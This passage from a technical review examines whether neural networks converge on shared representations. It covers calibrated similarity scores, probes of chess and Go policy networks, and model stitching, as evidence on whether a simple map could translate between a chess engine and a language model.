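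Each shuffle must repeat the search for the highest-scoring layer pair. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest score, that score still rose with depth in a simulation with random layers. The method also assumes that the items are interchangeable, which successive positions from one chess game are not. A study of chess networks would therefore need shuffles that account for which game each position came from.

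### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 204 pairs of vision and language models. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | What has to agree | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
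| Procrustes | Positions of all items after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The Procrustes result matters most for translation. The Procrustes score measures the error that remains after fitting the rotation or reflection that best maps one network's representations onto the other's. After calibration, there is little sign that this error shrinks as language models improve, though it should if capable networks were converging up to a rotation.

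Networks don't agree on the distances between close neighbours either. A version of CKA that counts only nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse doesn't hold.

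However, a score can be well above chance without rising as models improve. Calibration removed much of the evidence that global similarity grows with capability, but it did not show that there is no global similarity. The remaining correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are also above zero.

### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues object to how the correction handles the search over layers. The chance level of CKA varies across layers because some have many more effective directions than others. The shuffled computation searches all the layers, so it tends to select the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair that produced the real score.

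Suppose that a language model's middle layers have a CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a chance level of 0.10. Calibrating these layers on their own gives a score of 0.44. If the search also includes a layer with a chance level of 0.45, the threshold for the whole search rises to about 0.45 and the calibrated score drops to 0.09, although the middle layers are as similar to the vision model as before. If this higher chance level grows faster with model size than the measured CKA does, the calibrated score can fall as models get larger even though the measured CKA rises.

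To test this, Shi and colleagues calculated the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

| Family | Trend in best-layer CKA before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold followed the highest chance level in all four families. The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any family. They also tried a corrected form of CKA whose chance level is zero at every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

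Their evidence is also limited. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They had also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its sign if they calibrated each layer pair before the search, but it reversed to −0.88.

Another of their results weakens the case for neighbour agreement. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations and scale each vector to unit length before computing similarities. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the resulting trend with model size is 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. Without the clipping, the trends are −1.00 and −0.92. The neighbour trend is robust to calibration, but its direction here depends on clipping, a routine step in preparing the data.

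### Agreement on links and on lengths

The contrast between local and global scores may also be misleading, because only the global ones depend on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* therefore uses minimum spanning trees for a global score that does not depend on exact distances. After calibration, this score was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

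Shi and colleagues point out that this correlation results largely from how the trees are constructed. A minimum spanning tree must link every item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one from the resulting loop would shorten the tree. Such links make up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. Only the remaining links, which join separate groups of neighbours, add global information. At least 93% of vision-language model pairs share more of these than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the number shared grows with model size.

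The spanning-tree study is more informative about distances. It weights each shared link by how well the two networks agree on its length, after putting their distances on a common scale. With lengths a and b, the weight is

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 0.39 of a full match. On average, this test left 39% of the original neighbour score and 35% of the tree score. At τ = 0.01, where even a 1% difference reduces the weight to 0.37, both fell to about 6%. Some decline is inevitable with a stricter test, but both scores also rose less steeply with model size, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

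### Agreement among more items

Neighbour agreement may be less local than it sounds. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. They compared the vision model DINOv2 with the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA. With 1,024 items, the two models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours, and their single nearest neighbours matched 5.8% of the time. With 15 million items, these figures fell to 0.8% and 0.1%. Both are still far above chance, which would give less than 0.0001%, but the models agree on almost none of the closest items.

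In a small collection, two networks may give an item the same nearest neighbour because the collection has no closer match. If only one other picture shows a vehicle, it will probably be the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car in both networks. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption about the same make of car, so the two networks disagree even though both neighbours are reasonable.

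A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of networks, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same modality. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When another model improved the captions of a million images by rewriting them at about 500 words each, scores between vision and language models were higher throughout but still fell as the collection grew.

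Agreement between vision and language was stable only when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1% of items. In a million items, that means the 10,000 nearest. The original test, with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, also covered about 1%. According to Koepke and colleagues, the local agreement that survived calibration is therefore agreement about broad categories. With a million items, the advantage of stronger language models also disappears for the ten nearest neighbours and returns for the nearest 1%.

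Shi and colleagues reply that the drop at least partly reflects a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large collection than in a small one. Their own measurements, on up to 16,384 captioned photographs, show that scale doesn't fully explain the drop. Doubling the collection lowered the neighbour score by about 33% between vision and language models, 14% between two vision models, and 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Chance agreement would fall by 50%. The two groups disagree about what to call this result, but both found that vision and language models agree much less at short distances than at long ones.

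Huh and colleagues also tested only images with a single caption each. Koepke and colleagues used datasets with up to 11 captions per image or 12 images per caption, and counted any version from the right source as a match. Scores still fell as they added versions. They attribute this drop to the measure, because an item's nearest neighbours are then likely to be other versions of the same item in one modality but different items in the other. A modified score that adapts the number of neighbours to the local density stayed stable.

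Evidence is mixed for the prediction that better language models will align better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured capability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday descriptions, recent models partly continued the trend. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the new models' alignment less accurately than simply using the average alignment of those models.

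The last comparison was between vision and language models, using ImageNet photographs with detailed captions. Agreement between two vision models served as the ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51–58% by representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similarly two networks rank all the distances between items.

Most of the CKA score came from very few directions. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions in which each network's activations varied most, the RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, compared with 0.55 when they kept all the directions. The other directions contained more than noise, because two models of the same modality still agreed when those directions were included. A linear map fitted to the three main directions could therefore score well on CKA and still lose most of the finer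 distinctions.

However, within single ImageNet classes, where all the distinctions are fine, the similarity between vision and language models measured by RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a much higher share than for the whole set of images. These results therefore don't divide neatly into shared categories and unshared details.

### Randomly initialised networks

Calibration by shuffling shows whether two networks agree more than they would on mismatched inputs, but not whether they learned to agree. That requires a comparison with untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) makes this comparison for language models, using 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised ones. Neighbour agreement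 with k = 5 was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

Untrained networks can have similar representations because they receive the same text and process it in similar ways. Two prompts that share many words will probably produce similar activations in any transformer, even one with random weights. Shuffling the prompts would destroy the similarity between networks, so it would remain after calibration against shuffled prompts. This similarity is real, but it comes from the input and the architecture, so it is not evidence that the networks have learned the same model of the world.

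Usama and Chang go further, arguing that training drives language models apart. Their CKA scores are uncalibrated, and chance could account for part of them because the layers have more dimensions than the 800 problems used. Chance can't account for the neighbour scores, whose chance level is below 0.01. The choice of layers is a bigger concern. The same study reports a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, higher than the 0.864 for randomly initialised ones, so the comparison may come out differently at different depths. The study also covers only language models, which share an architecture and an input, so it doesn't show how well an untrained vision model would agree with an untrained language model.

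Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Language models therefore seem to encode a problem in similar ways and then diverge as they prepare an answer.

The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). If similarity came from a shared and accurate model of reality, it should be greatest where the models succeed. Mathematics was the only area that fit this pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

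Information that two models share may also have little effect on what they do. A probe trained to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a test with more problems.

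### Why shared neighbours don't guarantee a linear map

The best-supported finding relevant to translation is that vision and language models agree on which inputs belong to the same broad neighbourhood. Even perfect agreement of this kind wouldn't guarantee that one linear map could translate between two networks. Suppose two networks each use a single number to represent each of nine chess positions: three openings, three attacks and three endgames.

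| Group | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Attacks | 10, 11, 12 | 20, 21, 22 |
| Endgames | 20, 21, 22 | 10, 11, 12 |

In both networks, the two nearest neighbours of every position are the other two in its group, so the neighbour score with k = 2 is 1, compared with 0.25 by chance. Yet the best affine map from the engine to the language model, roughly 0.5x + 5.4, accounts for only a quarter of the variation. It sends the three attacks to about 10.5, 11 and 11.5, where the language model represents endgames, so a language model that received these translations would describe an attack as an endgame.

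Each group has its own exact map. Openings need no change, attacks need 10 added, and endgames need 10 subtracted. But to use these maps, an interface would first have to identify each position's group, and a single affine map can't do that.

With more dimensions, rearranged groups are less of an obstacle. An affine map from a space of 1,024 dimensions can send the centres of up to 1,025 groups anywhere, provided the centres are affinely independent. Differences within the groups are harder to translate, because an affine map always turns equal differences into equal differences. Suppose exposing the king shifts the engine's activations in the same direction in every kind of position, while the language model uses one direction for attacks and another for endgames. No affine map can then translate the change correctly for both attacks and endgames, even if every position has the same neighbours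 in both networks.

Nobody has shown that real networks differ in this way, but the mismatch between their distances does seem irregular. If one network simply stretched long distances more than short ones, a single curve could convert its distances into the other network's. Shi and colleagues fitted the best such curve to pairs of vision and language models. In a typical pair, the curve removed only about 0.1% of the mismatch left by a straight line.

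Low global scores don't rule out a linear map, since CKA and Procrustes both penalise stretching that an affine map could undo. None of these five studies fitted an affine map between two networks' activations and tested it on held-out examples, and none included a chess engine. If the pattern they found for images and captions also holds for chess, a language model might be able to use a simple map to identify the kind of position, but two positions that differ by a single pawn would be much harder to tell apart, even when the best move depends on that pawn.

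## The view that narrowly trained policy networks diverge from language models

A policy network learns to choose actions, such as chess moves, and its training rewards only those choices. According to the divergence view, there may therefore be no simple map from such a network's representations to a language model's.

### What a single task leaves open

If two chess positions call for the same move, a policy network can represent them identically without playing any worse. It can also represent them differently, because training does little to penalise extra information. The task therefore determines the minimum information the representation must contain, but not what else it contains.

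Suppose the best move depends only on whether the enemy king is exposed (k = 1) or safe (k = −1). A commentator would also mention whether a player has two pawns on the same file, called doubled pawns (d = 1), or not (d = −1). If all four combinations of k and d are equally common, three networks could play identically while storing different numbers.

| Numbers stored | Best affine map to d | Best map of any kind to d |
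|---|---|---|
| k | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |
| k and d | Exact | Exact |
| k and k × d | No better than guessing | Exact |

The network that stores only k has discarded the information about the pawns. The network that stores k and k × d has kept it, but recovering it takes a nonlinear map that multiplies the two numbers. A simple map could carry the pawn structure into a language model only from the network that stores d itself, and a researcher could not tell from the moves which of the three networks they had.

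A policy may also depend on distinctions that people have no words for. Researchers have extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters.

Huh and colleagues make an exception to their hypothesis for special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. They write that a single purpose may allow shortcuts, or effective representations "detached from reality", which may be more efficient than a general model of the world. They expect this to matter more if limits on energy or computing power hinder further scaling. They also see less convergence in robotics than in vision and language, which they attribute partly to slow, expensive hardware that limits the training data.

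CLIP's alignment with language models drops after further training on image classification. The narrowness of the training may be the reason, since classification is a narrower task than matching images to captions. But that training also replaced captions with labels, so the loss of language could have caused the drop instead.

### When many tasks determine the representation

If one task doesn't fully determine a network's representation, enough tasks should. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove this for an idealised system in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Each situation is described by D hidden numbers, which in chess might include the lead in material and the safety of the king. The system receives noisy measurements of these numbers, possibly transformed by a function that maps different inputs to different outputs. It must answer N yes-or-no questions,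 each about whether a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, c · x, exceeds a threshold b.

An optimal system outputs the correct probability of "yes" for each question, and this probability reveals more than the answer does. Let μ be the average of t unscrambled measurements, and let σ be the size of the noise in each. If the weights c have length 1, the probability is

p = Φ((c · μ − b)√t / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.5 puts μ exactly on the threshold, and a probability of 0.84 puts it one standard error above. With two hidden numbers, the answer to one question therefore places μ somewhere on a line. A second question with different weights gives another line, and the two lines cross at a single point. In general, D questions with linearly independent weights determine all D numbers. Since the system computes its outputs from its internal state,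 that state must contain μ.

A linear map can also recover μ from the state, at least approximately, if the system produces its probabilities with a sigmoid function. The sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so inverting Φ leaves something close to a weighted sum of activations. The proof needs the noise because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, regardless of how far μ lies from the threshold.

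Vafidis and colleagues tested the theory on recurrent networks and small transformers. They fitted a linear decoder for two hidden numbers on three quarters of the possible values and tested it on the remaining quarter. In recurrent networks, the decoder accounted for 96% of the variation in that quarter, compared with 97% when they fitted it on the whole range. Decoders generalised poorly when the networks had learned fewer tasks than there were hidden numbers. In transformers, decoders worked almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as hidden numbers. Vafidis and colleagues therefore suggest that task diversity is the key factor in convergence.

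The theorem gives conditions under which a network must encode the hidden numbers. A network trained on one question may encode them anyway, as the network that stores both k and d does, so the theorem doesn't prove that a single task causes divergence.

Chess may not be a single task in the relevant sense, either. AlphaZero and Leela estimate the outcome of the game as well as the best move, so they have to distinguish a winning position from a losing one even if both call for the same recapture. Preferring one move to another is also a yes-or-no question, so ranking all the legal moves amounts to answering many such questions at once. The theorem can't settle whether chess qualifies, because it assumes noisy measurements and smooth boundaries between "yes" and "no". A chess network receives the exact position, and moving one pawn by one square can reverse the right answer.

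### The same sentences under different objectives

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, they trained two-layer transformers on Brocanto2, an artificial language of 13 words that describes moves in a board game. One network learned to predict the next token. A second learned from labelled examples to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third learned the same judgement by policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a network according to the rewards its outputs receive.

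The researchers tabulated how dissimilar each network's representations were for every pair of sentences, then correlated the tables. The tables for prediction and supervised judgement correlated at only 0.08 in both layers. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain this low correlation, because across ten runs from different random starts, the prediction networks' tables correlated with each other at about 0.71 and the judgement networks' at about 0.77.

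A network trained on both tasks correlated with the judgement network at 0.36 in the first layer and 0.54 in the second, and with the prediction network at 0.30 in the first and 0.27 in the second. Adding an objective thus moved the representation part of the way towards that of a network trained on that objective alone, which is consistent with the argument about task diversity.

The agreement between runs poses a problem for the underdetermination argument, however. If a narrow task allows many different representations, networks trained on it should differ from run to run. Yet the judgement networks agreed with each other slightly more than the prediction networks did. Judgement training seems to have produced much the same solution each time, but a different one from prediction training. Some of this agreement may come from the shared architecture and input, since even untrained networks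 can have similar representations.

The experiment gives limited evidence about translation. The prediction network saw only grammatical sentences, while the judgement network also saw ungrammatical ones, so the networks differed in training data as well as objective. A low correlation between distances also doesn't rule out an affine map between the two networks' representations.

The evidence on the policy-gradient network is less direct because it comes from a comparison with human brains. Yang and colleagues scanned 102 adults on their first day of learning Brocanto2 and tested how well each network's table of dissimilarities matched the patterns of brain activity. The prediction network's table matched activity across much of the brain. The policy-gradient network judged grammar with about 96% accuracy, but its table showed no significant match.

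This doesn't establish that policy gradients and prediction produce different representations, because the analysis counted only the variation that each network explained and the others in the comparison didn't. A policy-gradient network that shared much of its structure with the prediction network could therefore show no match of its own. All the networks also processed language, so the experiment didn't test a policy that had never received any.

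### Human concepts in chess and Go networks

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), offers evidence from a transformer with 270 million parameters that handles only chess and plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, from the activations in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. The probes were 70% to 85% accurate in layers 2 to 5, but only 50% to 65% accurate by layer 15. Guessing would be 50% accurate. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations the network uses to win diverge from human thinking.

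Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether probes could still detect the concepts in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate there. The paper reports a drop of 10–20%, but the accuracies it lists fell by 1 to 12 percentage points. Even a small drop matters for translation, because a map fitted to familiar positions may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

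The decline across layers could have causes other than an increasingly alien way of playing. Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline from an untrained network, so part of the accuracy in early layers may come from the board notation in the network's input. Their most flexible probe, a small neural network that received the activations for the whole input, reached only 57–67% on standard chess, while a sparse linear probe reached 77–86%. With enough data, the flexible probe should have done at least as well. Its weak results suggest that the data or the training limited the probes' accuracy, which might also explain some of the low scores in late layers.

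Late layers may also drift from human concepts because they are close to the output. Usama and Chang found that language models become much less similar to each other as they prepare an answer. If the same happens in chess networks, the drift comes from converting a position into a move, and the middle layers would be a better source for translation than the last ones.

AlphaZero is a stronger test of whether human concepts arise without human data, because it learned only from games against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained sparse linear probes on the network's activations. They took many of their concepts, including mobility and king safety, from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and defined 116 more, such as forks and pins. For each concept, they used 50,000 to 100,000 training positions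 from human games.

McGrath and colleagues also trained the same probes on the raw input and on random numbers. The raw input is an important control because the board already determines every one of these concepts, so the network can only lose information about the position or make it easier to read. The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from the raw input, so the network had partly computed them. The probes tended to recover the concepts incompletely, though, and McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe reveals a correlation and doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

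These results count against the idea that a self-taught policy shares nothing with human thought. But they are compatible with the underdetermination argument, because programmers put mobility and king safety into Stockfish to help predict who is winning, and AlphaZero is trained to predict that too. A concept that commentators use but that does little to predict the result would be a harder test. Harini and colleagues tried to predict human moves from Leela's activations with a probe, and failed. This may be such a case, since a strong engine doesn't need to represent a weaker player's mistakes.

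Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, came closer to testing language itself. They collected 9,524 games of Go on full-sized boards, with about 458,000 comments by volunteer reviewers. They trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations for a position, whether the comment contained each of 30 Go terms. They probed two policy networks, one trained to imitate 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning.

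Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
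| Cut | Keeping two groups from connecting | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one with the same architecture. The average for Go terms was only about 0.7, but comments are noisy labels because reviewers often leave out a threat both players can see, or mention one that never occurred in the game. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, so a probe can also succeed by detecting the situations in which reviewers use a word.

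The terms were easiest to predict from later layers, the opposite of what Lomasov and colleagues found in chess. Simple patterns on the board, such as walls of stones, were easy to detect in early layers. Tomlin and colleagues infer that comments describe more abstract features, which the networks compute later. The two studies used different games, concepts and architectures, so it is unclear why their results differ. Anyone translating from a policy would have to find the best layer by experiment.

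### An action model that receives instructions in words

*Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) reports much stronger agreement between action and language. Milano and Nolfi trained an agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent received an image of its surroundings and an instruction such as "pick up the blue key", and learned to copy the actions of a program that solves the task. Its language component had no pretraining, so only the training on actions shaped its representations of the instructions.

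Milano and Nolfi gave the same 108 instructions to the agent and to several language models, then compared each instruction's nearest neighbours. With k = 15, the agent shared 68–70% of its neighbours with Qwen, LLaMA and DeepSeek, compared with 13% for random vectors. The language models shared 83–93% with each other. But the agent shared only 35% with BERT, another text model, and 31% with CLIP's text encoder.

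The high scores may reflect little more than both networks grouping instructions by verb phrase. The 108 instructions combine six phrases, such as "go to" and "pick up", with three objects and six colours, so each instruction shares its phrase with 17 others. If both networks place these 17 closest to the instruction but order them in unrelated ways, the two sets of k nearest neighbours, drawn from the same 17, would still share k/17 of their members on average.

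| k | Shared by the agent and LLaMA | Expected from grouping by phrase alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The measured scores are slightly below the expected ones at every k, so they give no evidence that the agent and the language model agree on anything finer than the verb phrase. A test for agreement up to rotation also found little agreement. After the best rotation, the mismatch with the three language models was 0.75–0.80, on a scale where random vectors score about 1.

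Even the agreement on verb phrases may come from the shared wording rather than from learning to act. An untrained network might show the same similarity, and a comparison with random vectors doesn't rule that out. More importantly, the agent received language as input, whereas an engine such as Leela receives only a board and so has no sentences to group by their wording.

### Networks that predict the consequences of actions

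World models are closer to policies than language models are, because they predict what will happen next from the current state and an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models for five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and handling a rope. Each model received its images through a different frozen image encoder. The researchers then used the neighbour score to compare the layers that make each model's predictions with those of the best model.

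Models built on two of the encoders, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference model on most tasks during the first ten passes through the data. To check whether the models merely inherited this similarity from the encoders, Li and colleagues compared the encoders directly. After one pass, agreement was usually lower in the prediction layers than in the encoders, but it had often risen again by the tenth. Training on a common prediction task therefore seems to have created new agreement, though the agreement didn't keep growing steadily with longer training.

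A model built on ResNet, a convolutional network, had representations very different from those of the other models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, since the other encoders were all transformers. But the ResNet model also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so lower competence could be part of the reason.

Li and colleagues also used small trained networks to join the early prediction layers of one model to the late layers of another. The combined models succeeded in 72–90% of attempts at a simple maze task, but in 0–64% at a harder navigation task. The worst results came from combinations that began with the MAE model's layers, and that model was itself weak at the harder task.

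This convergence is compatible with the divergence view, because a world model isn't trained as narrowly as a policy. To predict the next image, it must represent everything that will change in the scene, whether or not it affects the best action. A policy for the same maze could ignore a moving object that never blocks its path, while a world model would lose accuracy if it did. The results fit the idea that broad prediction makes networks alike, but they don't show what happens when training rewards only the action.

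### Agreement between policies

The available evidence suggests that policies trained for the same task tend to develop similar representations, which would be unlikely if narrow training left representations largely unconstrained. The policy-gradient networks of Yang and colleagues correlated at about 0.7 across random starts. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time and found that chess concepts developed in a very similar way. The two Go policies differed in architecture, input and training method, yet their probe scores for individual words correlated at 0.97.

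The Go result is weaker than it looks because it compares lists of scores rather than activations. Both lists depend on how consistently reviewers use each word. A term tied to a simple corner pattern will be easy to predict from almost any competent network, while an ambiguous word such as "up" will be hard to predict from any of them. The two policies could therefore produce nearly the same list while representing positions quite differently.

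In each of these cases, the networks also learned the same game or language. The cases show that a task can lead to a reproducible representation, but not that policies for different tasks, such as chess and driving, have anything in common. Policies could also agree with each other without agreeing with language models. In the Brocanto2 experiment, the judgement networks agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with the network trained on prediction.

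### The missing direct comparison

A direct test would give the same positions to a policy that has never processed text and, as written descriptions, to a language model, then measure how similar their activations are. Tomlin and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2022, suggesting that Go policies be related to the representations of a large language model, but none of these studies carries out the direct test. The claim that game-playing policies diverge from language models and the opposite claim that they converge therefore both rest on inference. Divergence is inferred from what the policies' training leaves open, differences between small language networks, and probes for human concepts.

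Such a test would need an untrained language model as a baseline and shuffles that respect game boundaries. It should also cover many layers of both networks, since the chess and Go results differ on where human concepts are easiest to read.

A low score would still be ambiguous, because the policy might have discarded what the description mentions or the language model might have failed to infer the position from the description. Comparing language models of different chess strength could help separate these explanations. If their similarity to the engine rose with their strength, the gap would probably come at least partly from what the weaker models don't represent about chess. If similarity stayed low even for models that play well, the policy's narrow training would be the more likely cause.

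## What model stitching shows about shared structure

Similarity scores compare two networks' representations but don't test whether one network can use the other's. Model stitching tests this directly by joining the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs nearly as well as the receiver did alone, many researchers infer that the two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Several stitching experiments show how this inference can fail.

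### How stitching works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze both trained networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Choose where to cut each network.
3. Insert a stitching layer T at the join. For an input x, the stitched network computes g₂(T(f₁(x))), where f₁ is the sender up to its cut and g₂ is the receiver after its cut.
4. Train T, and nothing else, on a task such as labelling images.
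5. Measure the stitched network's accuracy on test data and compare it with the receiver's own.

If the receiver labels 95% of images correctly and the stitched network 92%, the stitching penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is about 97%.

The stitching layer is usually affine. Convolutional networks divide an image into a grid and keep a vector of numbers for each position. Their stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position. For a 7×7 grid with 64 numbers per position, this layer has 4,160 adjustable numbers, while an affine map on the whole grid would have about 9.8 million. Researchers keep the layer small so that it will translate the sender's activations rather than learn the task by itself.

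Training T on the task is called task loss matching. The alternative, direct matching, fits T without using the task loss, by making T(f₁(x)) as close as possible to the activations the receiver produces for the same input. For an affine layer, this is ordinary least squares and needs no labels.

The two methods can produce very different maps. Suppose the receiver is the chess network from the first section, which stores the lead in material, a, and king safety, b, and computes 2a + b. The sender stores only the resulting evaluation, s. Task loss matching can learn to pass on s/2 as the material lead and 0 as king safety, since 2 × s/2 + 0 = s. The stitched network then evaluates every position correctly. But when a = 1 and b = 4, the receiver gets a = 3 and b = 0, so a one-pawn lead with a safe king becomes a three-pawn lead with a less safe one. Direct matching would expose the problem,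 because if a and b are independent and vary equally, its best fit accounts for only half of their variation.

Direct matching can also be too strict, because it counts errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes direct matching as "overly penalizing" and task loss matching as "overly forgiving". The paper proposes a compromise in which the stitched network must reproduce the receiver's activations in every layer from the join to the one before the output.

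### Which networks can be stitched

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They took AlexNet, an image classifier trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, and replaced its early layers with those of three other networks in turn. One of these was also trained on ImageNet, one on a collection of scenes called Places, and one on both. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images that each stitched network misclassified, compared with 43% for AlexNet alone.

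| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%, as expected if the networks use different coordinates. Adding one made the first two layers almost interchangeable, regardless of which dataset the source network was trained on. The fifth layer of the Places network was much less compatible, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to later layers being more specific to their task.

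Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks represent their inputs alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The architectures included convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer.

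Networks trained with different objectives were nearly as compatible. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues joined networks that learned their features from unlabelled photographs to one trained with labels, with a penalty of up to about 5 points. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although the CKA between the two networks was as low as 0.35 at some layers.

They also trained a network only to distinguish animals from objects, and stitched it to one that distinguished all ten classes. The first half of the animal-object network's layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own. Training on a narrow task therefore doesn't necessarily remove information that a broader task needs, at least from the early layers. However, both networks were trained on the same photographs, and chess and language differ far more than these two tasks do.

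Stitching can also show that one representation is more useful than another, which a symmetric score such as CKA can't. Bansal and colleagues joined early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images to the later layers of one trained on 10,000, and the stitched network outperformed the original 10,000-image network. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, but not the other way round. This fits the view that better networks learn better versions of the same features.

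Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared the two ways of fitting the layer on pairs of convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. Task loss matching nearly restored the receiver's accuracy in most cases, and the worst stitch still reached 80% of it. Direct matching performed fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several. This suggests that at those layers the two networks' activations aren't close to affine copies of each other, even though one network can do its task with the other's.

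When Csiszárik and colleagues trained the stitching layer on the task, the stitched activations moved further from the receiver's normal ones. That distance could only grow, because training started from the direct-matching solution, but CKA also tended to fall as performance improved. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself and trained the layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas it averaged about 0.9 for ordinary stitched pairs.

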